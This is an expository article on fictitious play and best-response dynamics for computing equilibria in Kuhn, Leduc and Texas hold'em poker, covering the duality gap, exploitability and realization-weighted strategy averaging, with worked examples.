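# Fictitious play and best-response dynamics in poker games: convergence, cycling and the duality gap

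## What game is being solved, and what are the two procedures?

Fictitious play and best-response dynamics are two procedures for solving a game, which means finding strategies that no player could improve on alone. Both start from arbitrary strategies. In each round, every player switches to the strategy that earns the most against the opponent's earlier play. Fictitious play responds to the average of all the strategies the opponent has used so far, while best-response dynamics responds only to the latest one.

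Two-player poker is a natural test for both procedures, because the players hide their cards and have reason to bluff. It is also *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Much of the experimental work uses two miniature versions, Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, which a computer can solve exactly by other means.

### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), cut the game down until a complete analysis by hand became possible. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king, in rising order. Each player pays an ante of one chip and draws one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player then either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. A player who faces a bet either folds, giving up the ante, or calls by matching the bet. Nobody may raise. That leaves five ways for the betting to go:

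| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | – | higher card wins 1 |
| checks | bets | folds | second player wins 1 |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
| bets | folds | – | first player wins 1 |
| bets | calls | – | higher card wins 2 |

With six possible deals, the game has thirty endings.

Each player sees their own card and the betting, but not the opponent's card. A player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Those two positions form an *information set*, which consists of all the positions that a player cannot tell apart. Each player has six information sets, one for each combination of three cards and two betting situations. The first player's situations are the opening move and the response to a bet after checking. The second player's are the response to a check and the response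 to a bet.

A *pure strategy* is a complete plan, with one action fixed for every information set. Each player has six two-way choices, and so 2⁶ = 64 plans. *Kuhn Poker Description*, a worked example for game-solving software, therefore counts 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of plans. Kuhn counted 27 plans for the first player. A first player who opens with a bet never has to respond to one, so only three plans for each card differ in practice (check and fold, check and call, or bet), which gives 3³ = 27. The second player's 64 plans all remain distinct, because the opponent decides which of the two situations arises. Both counts appear in the literature for the same game.

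Players can also randomise. With a *mixed strategy*, a player draws a whole plan at random before the hand starts. A *behaviour strategy* gives a probability to each action at each information set, and the player makes a new random choice at every decision. For players who never forget what they have seen and done, the two forms can achieve the same results, but a behaviour strategy is usually far more compact.

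### The equilibria, and why bluffing makes them random

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by deviating alone. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average winnings when the first player uses x and the second uses y. In a zero-sum game the pair (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium exactly when

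u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y) for every x and every y.

The number in the middle is the same at every equilibrium and is called the *value* of the game. Playing x\* guarantees the first player at least that much on average, whatever the opponent does.

Kuhn found the equilibria by first striking out bad choices. Nobody should call with the jack, which always loses a showdown, or fold the king, which always wins one. Once those are gone, neither player gains anything by betting the queen when a check is possible. Five probabilities remain open, three for the first player and two for the second, and at equilibrium they take these values:

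| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability a | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| Queen | checks | calls with probability a + 1/3 | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | bets with probability 3a | calls | bets | calls |

The parameter a can be any number from 0 to 1/3, so the first player has a family of equilibrium strategies, while the second player has only one. The value of the game is −1/18, so the first player loses about 0.056 chips per hand on average. Kuhn thought this loss was plausibly due to having to move first.

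The solution looks much more complicated in mixed strategies. Kuhn listed twelve basic mixtures of plans for the first player and two for the second. When these are written as behaviour strategies, the first player's twelve all lie on the single line traced out by varying a, and the second player's two are the same strategy.

The fractions come from making the opponent indifferent between calling and folding. When a is above zero and the second player faces a bet while holding the queen, the bet comes from a king three times as often as from a jack. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 1. The same calculation explains the second player's 1/3. If the first player checks a queen, the second player always bets with a king and bets with a jack one time in three, so calling and folding again both lose 1 on average.

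Both players need randomness, because every fixed choice has a reply that makes it wrong. Suppose the second player always bluffs by betting the jack after a check. A first player with the queen then faces a jack or a king equally often, breaks even by calling, and should always call. But against an opponent who always calls, the bluff loses two chips instead of one, so the second player should stop bluffing. A bet then can only mean the king, so the first player should always fold the queen. That makes bluffing profitable again, since it turns a loss of one chip into a gain of one whenever the first player has the queen, and loses one extra chip when the first player has checked the king. The first player can avoid bluffing altogether (a = 0, which means never opening with a bet), but must still call at random with the queen.

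Kuhn also solved the game for other ratios of bet to ante and found that players no longer need to randomise when the bet is at least twice the ante. The first player always checks and never calls with the queen, the second player bets only with the king, and the value of the game is 0. Nobody bluffs, because a bluff risks at least as much against a king as it can win from a queen. Hidden cards therefore force players to randomise only if the bet is small enough relative to the ante to make bluffing worthwhile.

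### Leduc poker

Southey, Bowling and colleagues built Leduc hold'em to keep the strategic elements of Texas hold'em in a game of manageable size (*Bayes' Bluff*, 2012, first presented in 2005). The deck has six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Each of the two players antes one chip and receives one private card. A first round of betting follows, with bets and raises of 2 chips. The dealer then reveals one public card, and a second round follows with bets and raises of 4. Each round allows at most one bet and one raise. Under the showdown rules given in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), a player whose private card matches the public card wins. Otherwise the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. A player can lose at most 13 chips, made up of the ante, 4 chips in the first round and 8 in the second.

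The public card and the second round make the game much bigger than Kuhn poker. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) counts 5,520 endings and 936 information sets for the two players together, against 30 and 12 in that game. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) gives 144 information sets per player, which is the count if you ignore suits, since they never affect who wins. Even with 144 information sets, each offering at least two choices, a player has more than 10⁴³ plans, counting separately those that differ only in choices that never arise.

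The name "Leduc poker" also refers to other variants of this game. *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer, 2023) describes a deck with three suits and a limit of either one or two raises per round. Numbers from different papers are comparable only when the rules match.

Nobody can write out a table of payoffs with 10⁴³ rows, but a best response can still be computed without comparing plans one by one. Southey and colleagues describe a calculation that starts at the endings of the game and works backwards. It weights each payoff by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead there, then sums the weighted payoffs over all the cards the opponent might hold. At each of the player's own information sets, it keeps the action with the highest total. A routine that takes a strategy and returns a best response to it is called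 a *best-response oracle*, and both procedures need little else.

### The two procedures as update rules

George W. Brown proposed fictitious play in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 paper as a way to compute the value of a zero-sum game. The players take turns in Brown's version. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005) points out that Brown mentioned simultaneous moves only as a minor variant, although nearly all later work adopted them. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that either version solves every two-player zero-sum game in the long run.

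Answering only the latest strategy is an older idea in economics. Lecture notes from Heidelberg University present it as "Cournot adjustment", or myopic best response, and it too has a simultaneous and a sequential form. (Mathematicians also use the name "best-response dynamics" for a process in continuous time, which behaves differently.)

Let xₜ and yₜ be the first and second players' strategies in round t, and let Xₜ and Yₜ be the equal-weight averages of their strategies through round t. Let BR₁(y) be a best response by the first player to y, and BR₂(x) a best response by the second player to x.

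| | Fictitious play | Best-response dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| First player's next strategy | xₜ₊₁ = BR₁(Yₜ) | xₜ₊₁ = BR₁(yₜ) |
| Second player's, simultaneous version | yₜ₊₁ = BR₂(Xₜ) | yₜ₊₁ = BR₂(xₜ) |
| Second player's, alternating version | yₜ₊₁ = BR₂(Xₜ₊₁) | yₜ₊₁ = BR₂(xₜ₊₁) |
| Stored between rounds | both averages and the round number | both latest strategies |
| Usual output | the averages | the latest strategies |

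In the alternating version, the second player knows the first player's new strategy when choosing a response. This can change the outcome, as in Berger's example of a game outside poker in which two players both gain by making the same choice. If they start with different choices and switch at the same time, their choices still differ, which cannot happen if they take turns.

Fictitious play does not need to keep the whole history, because each average follows from the one before:

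Xₜ₊₁ = t/(t+1) · Xₜ + 1/(t+1) · xₜ₊₁.

The hundredth response moves the average only one hundredth of the way towards itself. In a game tree, the averaging takes some care because mixing two plans is not the same as averaging their action probabilities. Ganzfried (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games*, uses the simultaneous version, starts both players from a uniformly random strategy, and counts that starting strategy as one more strategy in the average. Best-response dynamics uses the same formula with a weight of 1 on the newest response, which discards all earlier strategies.

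Chakrabarti and colleagues' experiments treat the losses players respond to and the strategy the procedure returns as separate choices. Their fictitious play gives the oracle the sum of all past losses, while their best-response dynamics gives it only the last one. Both make one oracle call per player per round. For the output, they try the *last iterate*, which is the strategy from the most recent round, and *average iterates*, weighted equally or in favour of later rounds. One can therefore run best-response dynamics and report an average of its iterates.

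The choice of output matters in poker. The oracle described above always returns a pure strategy, even when several strategies tie for the best payoff, so after the first round the last iterate of either procedure is a pure strategy for each player. Kuhn poker has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so only an average of the iterates can reach one.

Kuhn's payoff table is small enough to follow a few rounds by hand. In this example of the alternating version, the first player starts by betting the jack and the king, and by checking the queen and folding it to a bet. The second player's best response is to bluff with the jack after a check and to call with the queen, so the first player loses half a chip per hand on average. In round 2, the first player switches to checking the jack and calling with the queen. Betting and checking the king now earn the same, and we assume the first player keeps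 betting it.

The two procedures agree up to this point. In best-response dynamics, the second player now responds only to the newest strategy, which never bluffs and always calls a bluff. The second player's best response is to stop bluffing and to fold the queen. If the tie over the king is broken the same way as before, the first player's best response to that is the strategy used at the start of the run.

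In fictitious play the second player instead faces a half-and-half average of the first player's first two strategies. Bluffing and calling are still profitable against it, so the second player repeats them, and in round 3 the first player repeats the answer from round 2. After three rounds, the first player's average strategy is to bet the jack a third of the time, call with the queen two thirds of the time and always bet the king, which is exactly the equilibrium strategy with a = 1/3. But the second player's average strategy going into round 3 is still to bluff and call every time. Whatever the second player adds to it in that round, the first player's best response in round 4 is again to check the jack and call with the queen, which moves the first player's average away from the equilibrium.

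## How is the distance from equilibrium measured?

In the fictitious-play run above, the first player's average strategy reached an equilibrium strategy after three rounds and moved off it in the fourth. To judge how much this change matters, we can measure how far the pair of strategies is from equilibrium, usually with the *duality gap*. This gap is measured in chips rather than probabilities, and it adds up what the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other's strategy stayed the same.

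### The duality gap

Write the game as a table A, with a row for each plan of the first player and a column for each plan of the second. Each entry is the first player's average winnings when those two plans meet. Let x and y list the probabilities that the players give to their plans. Then (Ay)ᵢ is what row i earns against y, and (Aᵀx)ⱼ is what x earns against column j. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, use the standard definition:

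Gap(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ.

The first term is the most the first player could win against y, by playing a best response. The second is the least that x could win against any reply. The definition is also the first term minus the second in a game tree, where it doesn't require the table.

To see that the gap is never negative, add and subtract the actual payoff u(x, y) = xᵀAy:

Gap(x, y) = [maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy] + [xᵀAy − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ].

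The payoff xᵀAy is an average of the numbers (Ay)ᵢ, weighted by x, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The first bracket, which is the first player's possible gain, is therefore at least zero. The payoff is also an average of the numbers (Aᵀx)ⱼ, weighted by y, so it cannot be less than the smallest of them, and the second player's possible gain is at least zero too. The sum is zero only if both gains are zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

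*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) notes that if the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an ε-Nash equilibrium. An ε-Nash equilibrium can have a gap as large as 2ε, because both players may be able to gain ε.

You can also split the gap around the value of the game, v:

Gap(x, y) = [maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − v] + [v − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ].

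Each bracket now depends on only one player's strategy. It is that strategy's *shortfall*, which is how much worse than v the player does against the best reply. Since v cancels, you can compute the gap without knowing the value of the game. The word "duality" comes from linear programming. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, shows that the two players' searches for the best worst case are dual linear programs with the same optimal value, v.

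### Computing a best response on the tree

Both terms of the gap require a best response, which is harder to calculate when cards are hidden. If the first player checks a queen and then faces a bet, the value of calling depends on how often the opponent would have bet with a jack and with a king. The best response therefore depends on the opponent's earlier choices as well as the later ones. In a game like chess, where nothing is hidden, you can ignore how the opponent reached the position.

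Schmid's algorithm therefore goes through the tree twice:

1. Start at the deal and work down. Give each position a weight: the probability of the cards, multiplied by the probability of every choice the opponent made on the way there. Leave out the best-responding player's own choices, since those are still open.
2. Start at the endings and work back up with these weights, as in Southey and colleagues' calculation, keeping the action with the highest total at each of the player's own information sets.

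The opponent's part of the weight is their *realization weight*, the probability that their own choices allow the position to be reached. Dividing each weight in an information set by the sum of the weights would give the probability of each hidden card, but the algorithm can skip this step because it doesn't change how the actions rank.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium strategy with a = 0, which never opens with a bet, and the second player bets and calls only with the king. What is the first player's best response?

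Each of the six deals has probability 1/6. Suppose the first player has checked a queen and faces a bet. The jack never bets, so its weight is 0, while the king always bets and has weight 1/6. Folding totals −1/6 and calling −2/6, so the player should fold. Now go back to the opening move with the queen. Checking wins 1 from the jack and loses 1 to the king, for a total of 0. Betting wins 1 from the jack, which folds, and loses 2 to the king, for a total of −1/6. The player should check. The same steps for the other cards give these totals:

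| First player's card | Check, then fold to a bet | Check, then call a bet | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/3 | −1/2 | **−1/6** |
| Queen | **0** | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| King | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/3** |

The best response bluffs with the jack because the second player folds the queen. It folds the queen to a bet because the second player bets only with the king. The jack, queen and king contribute −1/6 + 0 + 1/3 = 1/6 of a chip per hand.

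The first player's actual strategy is an equilibrium strategy, so the other term, its worst-case expected payoff, is the value of the game, −1/18. The gap is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9, or about 0.22 chips per hand.

The first player's strategy earns exactly −1/18 against this opponent, so the second player cannot gain by switching, and the whole 2/9 is the first player's possible gain. However, it is the second player's strategy that has a shortfall of 2/9, while the first player's has none. A player's possible gain therefore differs from the weakness of that player's strategy, although summing either quantity over the two players gives the same gap.

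### Names, factors of two and units

This quantity has several names, and the same name can refer to different numbers. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call the sum of the players' gains NashConv and divide it by the number of players to get exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also averages over the players. But Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, define NashConv as the full sum and note that it is sometimes called exploitability. Some authors use "Nash gap" for the sum and others for the larger of the two gains.

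| Quantity | Names in use | Value in the Kuhn example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both gains | duality gap, NashConv, sometimes Nash gap or exploitability | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 |
| Half the sum | exploitability | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| Larger gain | smallest ε for an ε-Nash equilibrium, sometimes Nash gap | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 |

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes half the duality gap as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the hands in each seat. The value of the game cancels out because one seat's advantage is the other's disadvantage.

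The two conventions are easy to mix up in Texas hold'em. One player posts a forced bet, the *big blind*, and the other posts half as much. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1 big blind in one seat and 0.5 in the other. Timbers and colleagues list this strategy at 1.50 big blinds, the sum of the two losses. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, list it at 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand (usually abbreviated mbb/h, or mbb/g with "g" for game), which is the average.

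Results for Kuhn and Leduc poker are usually in chips per hand, but *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports Kuhn in chips and Leduc in big blinds. Other authors rescale all payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, which shrinks the gap by the same factor. A Leduc player can lose at most 13 chips, so a gap of 0.13 chips would become 0.01. For comparison, Timbers and colleagues give a full gap of 4.74 for uniformly random play in Leduc.

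### Why averages help: convexity and regret

Fictitious play returns an average of many strategies, so we need to know how the gap of the average relates to the strategies that went into it. Realization weights make this relation simple. They represent a player's strategy as a list with one number for each action at each information set. Each number is the probability of that action multiplied by the probabilities of the player's own earlier actions leading to it. For example, if the first player always checks the queen and then calls a third of the time, "check, then call" has a weight of 1/3.

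The average payoff is a sum over the endings of the game. Each ending contributes its payoff multiplied by the probability of the cards, the first player's weight and the second player's weight. Each term contains only one weight from each player, so the average payoff is linear in x when y is fixed, and linear in y when x is fixed. It would not be linear in the action probabilities, because it multiplies a player's probabilities at successive decisions. Schmid again writes the average payoff as xᵀAy, but the rows and columns of the table A are now sequences of actions instead of whole plans.

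Now fix one possible reply x′ by the first player. What it earns, u(x′, y), is linear in y. The best response takes the highest of all these linear functions at each y, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards. So the first term of the gap is convex. The second term, with its minus sign, is convex in x for the same reason. The gap is therefore convex too: for any two pairs of strategies z and z′, and any λ between 0 and 1,

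Gap(λz + (1 − λ)z′) ≤ λ Gap(z) + (1 − λ) Gap(z′).

The gap is convex, so the gap of an average of strategies is at most the average of their gaps, and it can be much smaller. In the run above, the first player's opening strategy loses 1/2 a chip per hand against the best reply, and the strategy from rounds 2 and 3 loses 1/6. Their shortfalls are 4/9 and 1/9. Averaging the two strategies with weights 1/3 and 2/3 therefore gives a shortfall of at most 1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 2/9. The actual shortfall is zero, because this average is the equilibrium strategy with a = 1/3. The gap need not fall in every round, though, because a newly added response can have a large gap of its own.

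A stronger result links the gap to *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned in total by using the best single fixed strategy in every past round. After T rounds the two players' regrets are

R₁ = maxₓ′ Σₜ u(x′, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ),

R₂ = Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min_y′ Σₜ u(xₜ, y′).

Add them, and the payoffs the players actually received cancel. Because the payoff is linear, playing x′ against every yₜ in turn earns the same total as playing it T times against their average Y_T. The same holds for a fixed y′ and the first player's average X_T. Dividing by T leaves

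(R₁ + R₂)/T = maxₓ′ u(x′, Y_T) − min_y′ u(X_T, y′) = Gap(X_T, Y_T).

The first two rounds of fictitious play in the Kuhn example confirm this. The second player used the same strategy in both rounds, bluffing with the jack and calling with the queen. The first player earned −1/2 and then 1/6, a total of −1/3. The best fixed strategy would have earned 1/6 each round, a total of 1/3, so the first player's regret is 1/3 − (−1/3) = 2/3. The second player's strategy was already the best reply to the first player's average strategy, so the second player's regret is 0. Averaged over the two rounds, the regrets are 1/3 and 0, which add up to 1/3. The gap of the two average strategies is also 1/6 − (−1/6) = 1/3.

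The identity holds for any two sequences of strategies, however the players chose them, as long as the regrets are averaged with the same weights as the strategies. So if both players' average regrets tend to zero, the gap of their average strategies does too. This is why Chakrabarti and colleagues can turn bounds on regret into bounds on the gap. The identity implies nothing about the gap of the last iterate.

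At each step, fictitious play computes a best response to the opponent's average strategy, which is also the best fixed strategy against the opponent's past play. In the simultaneous version, the next pair of oracle calls therefore gives the duality gap of the current averages. In simultaneous best-response dynamics, the next pair gives the duality gap of the last iterates.

### What a low gap leaves open

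A low gap protects a player against a worst-case opponent, but it does not predict winnings against a weak one. In the Kuhn example, the second player's mistakes cost 2/9 of a chip per hand against a best response. Yet every equilibrium strategy of the first player loses 1/18 per hand to this opponent, the same as against a perfect one. *AlphaExploitem* addresses this by measuring a player's winnings as a fraction of what a best response to the same opponent would earn, which is 1/6 of a chip per hand in the Kuhn example.

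Timbers and colleagues found a similar difference in Leduc poker. A player they trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method had a gap of 4.78, slightly worse than random play. A best response would thus win about 2.39 per hand against it, averaged over the two seats, but a near-equilibrium strategy won only 0.72. A match result can therefore leave most of a strategy's weakness undetected. However, Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, strategies with low exploitability tend to beat their opponents reliably in practice.

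The gap also does not reflect how hard a weakness is to find. Schmid compares a strong chess player who loses to one very clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is clearly the better player.

Strategies can keep moving while the gap stays at zero, so telling whether a procedure has settled requires looking at the strategies themselves. In Kuhn poker, if the second player keeps to the equilibrium strategy, the first player can drift between a = 0 and a = 1/3 forever without the gap leaving zero. The gap can also be high when the strategies are very close to the equilibrium. Kubíček and colleagues describe a game outside poker where this happens because of the game's payoff function.

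### Games too large for an exact answer

Computing an exact best response requires going through the whole game, which is easy for Kuhn and Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues extended exact calculations to five games outside poker, including versions of liar's dice and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, and each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. A neural network's strategy must first be written out in full. *NashDreamer* (2026) does this by querying the trained network at every information set, then computes the gap of that strategy in the true game.

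Limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10¹⁴ decision points, so computing an exact best response is barely feasible. The no-limit version has over 10¹⁶⁰, which makes an exact computation infeasible, so researchers look for a good response instead. The best response wins at least as much on average, so the average winnings of the response they find are a lower bound on exploitability.

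Lisý and Bowling's method for poker, *local best response*, looks only one action ahead. It tracks the probability of each of the opponent's 1,326 possible hands. Whenever the opponent acts, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the opponent would take this action with that hand, then rescales the results to sum to one. To choose its own action, it assumes that both players will only check or call from then on, except that the opponent may fold at once to a bet. Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling and p the chance of winning the showdown. Calling is then worth

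pP − (1 − p)c.

For a raise of b, let f be the probability that the opponent folds, and p′ the chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. Raising is worth

fP + (1 − f)[p′(P + b) − (1 − p′)(c + b)].

Folding is worth zero, and the method picks the action with the highest value. Its average winnings over many hands are the estimate.

Lisý and Bowling tried this on four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. These programs had solved simplified versions of no-limit hold'em that lump similar hands together and allow few bet sizes. A fifth program distinguished all the cards but still used few bet sizes. The table gives the winnings of local best response in mbb/h when it could choose among 56 bet sizes, either throughout the hand or only in the last two of the four betting rounds:

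| Program | Betting in all rounds | Betting in last two rounds only |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Full-card program | 1,607 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs lost more than four times as much as they would have by folding every hand, although the top three in the 2016 competition had finished less than 24 mbb/h apart. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot by this measure, but Slumbot had beaten it in their match.

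The two columns also show how loose the bound can be. Local best response earned less when it had more freedom, because it bet before it had learned much about the opponent's hand. It did even worse against the full-card program. When Lisý and Bowling limited both sides to that program's own bet sizes, an exact best response won 90 mbb/h, while local best response lost 536. A loss by local best response is therefore no evidence that a program is close to equilibrium. This also applies to the result in *DeepStack* (2017), which reports that local best response lost over 350 mbb/g to the no-limit program of the same name.

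The alternative is to train an exploiter. Once you fix the opponent's strategy, finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem. Timbers and colleagues combined a neural network with a tree search that samples the opponent's hidden cards from their exact probabilities. In Leduc poker, their exploiter recovered 4.07 of the 4.74 chips available against random play. They also compared it with local best response on simple strategies in hold'em. (Their text describes the game as no-limit, but the label on the results and the size of the numbers fit limit hold'em.) The figures are full gaps in big blinds:

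| Strategy | Exact gap | Trained exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Neither method is always better. Local best response does well against a player who always calls, because it assumes calling for the rest of the hand, but it misses a third of the gap against random play. Each exploiter's result is a lower bound on the gap, so when several are used, the highest result is the most informative.

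Trained exploiters can also fail visibly. Kubíček and colleagues obtained some negative estimates in a game called Blotto, although the true gap cannot be negative. A falling estimate is harder to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests a player of liar's poker, a bluffing game about the digits on banknotes, at successive stages of its training. The exploiters' average winnings fell from about 1.0 to about 0.25 per round. The player may have come closer to equilibrium, or its remaining mistakes may have become harder for the exploiters to learn.

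## How are strategies averaged when players hold hidden cards?

If a strategy lists a probability for every complete plan, you can average two strategies entry by entry, but in Leduc poker the list would be far too long. A program could keep only the plans it has used and draw one at random before each hand, but the collection grows every round, and each new best response must account for all of it. Storing the action probabilities at each information set takes far less space. However, averaging them directly gives the wrong strategy, because a player may reach an information set often under one strategy and never under another.

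### Weighting by realization

In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) worked out how to run fictitious play using only action probabilities. They called the method *extensive-form fictitious play*, or XFP ("extensive form" is game theorists' term for a game tree). In each round, the best-response oracle finds each player's reply to the opponent's average strategy. XFP then mixes this reply into the player's own average, one information set at a time.

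At a given information set, let p(a) be the probability of action a under the old average, and let r be the realization weight of the information set under that average (the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead there). Let p′(a) and r′ be the same quantities for the new reply. If the reply gets a share λ of the new average, the new probability of action a is

p̄(a) = [(1 − λ) r p(a) + λ r′ p′(a)] / [(1 − λ) r + λ r′].

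In ordinary fictitious play λ = 1/(t+1), where t is the number of strategies already in the average. If r and r′ are both zero, the player never reaches that decision point, so any action probabilities can be used there.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the queen. The old average always checks and then calls a bet. The reply always bets, and its plan happens to include folding after a check, a situation that it never reaches. With equal shares for the two strategies, the results are:

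| | Old average | Reply | Correct mixture | Action-by-action average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of checking | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of calling a bet after a check | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Weight of "check, then call" | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Weight of "check, then fold" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

At the opening move both realization weights are 1, so the formula gives a plain average. After a check, r is 1 but r′ is 0, and the probability of calling is (1/2 × 1 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 × 0) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1. The result is the same as if the player tossed a coin before the hand to choose between the two strategies. A player who has checked must be using the old average, which always calls.

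Averaging two strategies action by action produces a player who sometimes checks the queen and then folds to a bet, although neither strategy does that. Against an opponent who always bets after a check, calling with the queen breaks even and folding loses one chip, so the mistake costs a quarter of a chip on average each time the first player holds the queen.

The weights make no difference at a player's first decision in a hand. The second player in Kuhn poker acts only once per hand, so plain averaging is correct for that player. For the first player, the weights matter only in the response to a bet after checking. In the three-round run of fictitious play described earlier, the first player checked the queen every time, so plain averaging of one fold and two calls gave the correct calling probability of 2/3.

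### Why the result matches ordinary fictitious play

Ordinary fictitious play averages strategies by drawing a complete plan from the old average with probability 1 − λ and from the reply with probability λ. Under this mixture, an information set has realization weight (1 − λ)r + λr′, where r and r′ are its weights under the old average and the reply. This sum is the denominator of the formula.

XFP reproduces these weights throughout the tree. Every player starts with a weight of 1. If the weight at an information set is correct, multiplying it by p̄(a) cancels the denominator and leaves (1 − λ)r p(a) + λr′ p′(a), which is the correct weight for reaching that information set and taking action a. The weight is therefore also correct at the player's next information set, and so on to the end of the game.

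Payoffs depend on strategies only through these weights, so the opponent has the same best responses to XFP's average as to the mixture of plans, and the duality gap is the same. If both procedures break ties in the same way, they match round by round, so any convergence guarantee for ordinary fictitious play also applies to XFP.

The argument requires *perfect recall*, meaning that players remember everything they have seen and done. If a player forgot an earlier action, positions in the same information set could have different weights, leaving no single r for the formula.

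The link between regret and the duality gap also depends on averaging in this way, because it requires an average strategy to earn the average of what its component strategies earn. In the queen example, the correct mixture does so, but the action-by-action average earns less.

### How far the average moves

You can rearrange the formula to show the size of each step:

p̄(a) = p(a) + s [p′(a) − p(a)], where s = r′ / (t r + r′).

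If the reply never reaches the information set, s is zero and nothing changes there. If both strategies always reach it, s is the usual 1/(t+1). Suppose that after 99 rounds the average strategy reaches an information set only 1% of the time, and the hundredth reply always reaches it. Then s = 1/(0.99 + 1), or about a half. The reply moves the action probabilities about halfway towards its own choice, although no realization weight changes by more than 0.01. Action probabilities can therefore change sharply at rarely reached information sets while the average strategy's realization weights change slowly.

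Another option is to store the realization weights and average them entry by entry. The weights of the actions at each information set must add up to the weight of the information set, and dividing each action's weight by that total recovers its probability. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses this representation for a different algorithm. In Leduc poker, the representation takes fewer than 450 numbers per player.

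XFP's best-response step takes time proportional to the number of positions in the game. The averaging step takes time proportional to the number of the player's information sets, and can take less if the best response is a pure strategy. A pure strategy chooses one action at each decision, so its realization weight is zero after every other action and the update can skip those branches.

In *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm*, Schulze (2023) found that rounding errors accumulated over long runs until the action probabilities no longer added up to one. In some cases the calculated exploitability was even negative. Schulze therefore rescaled the probabilities in every round.

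Counterfactual regret minimization, a widely used family of poker algorithms, requires the same kind of average. These algorithms adjust the action probabilities at each information set according to the regret there. As Schulze explains, the strategy that converges to equilibrium averages the action probabilities from all rounds, weighting each round's by the player's own realization weight.

### Choosing the best action at each information set separately

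The fold in the queen example was arbitrary. A best response can include any action at a point the player never reaches, because that action doesn't affect the payoff. Several versions of fictitious play instead compute the best action at every information set, as if play had reached it, and then average the strategies action by action.

In *A Learning Process for Games*, Hendon, Jacobsen and colleagues (1990) assigned a separate player to each information set. They assumed that every action starts with some positive probability, so players can form beliefs about hidden information everywhere in the game. With perfect information, where nothing is hidden, their process always converges to an equilibrium. With hidden information, they showed only that if the strategies and beliefs converge, the limit is a *sequential equilibrium*, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium in which players also act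 sensibly at information sets that normal play never reaches.

In *Fictitious Play in Extensive Form Games*, Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996) interpreted fictitious play as the thinking that players do before a single game. They concluded that defining the process on a game tree was "somewhat problematic" and studied two definitions. Under a condition of initial uncertainty, if either version converges, it converges to a sequential equilibrium. They proved that the process converges in games of perfect information, apart from exceptional cases, but this result doesn't cover poker.

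Heinrich and colleagues implemented one of the two definitions by moving every action probability a fraction 1/(t+1) of the way towards the best response, regardless of the realization weights. In Leduc poker, the exploitability of the resulting strategies remained noisy, while XFP came much closer to equilibrium.

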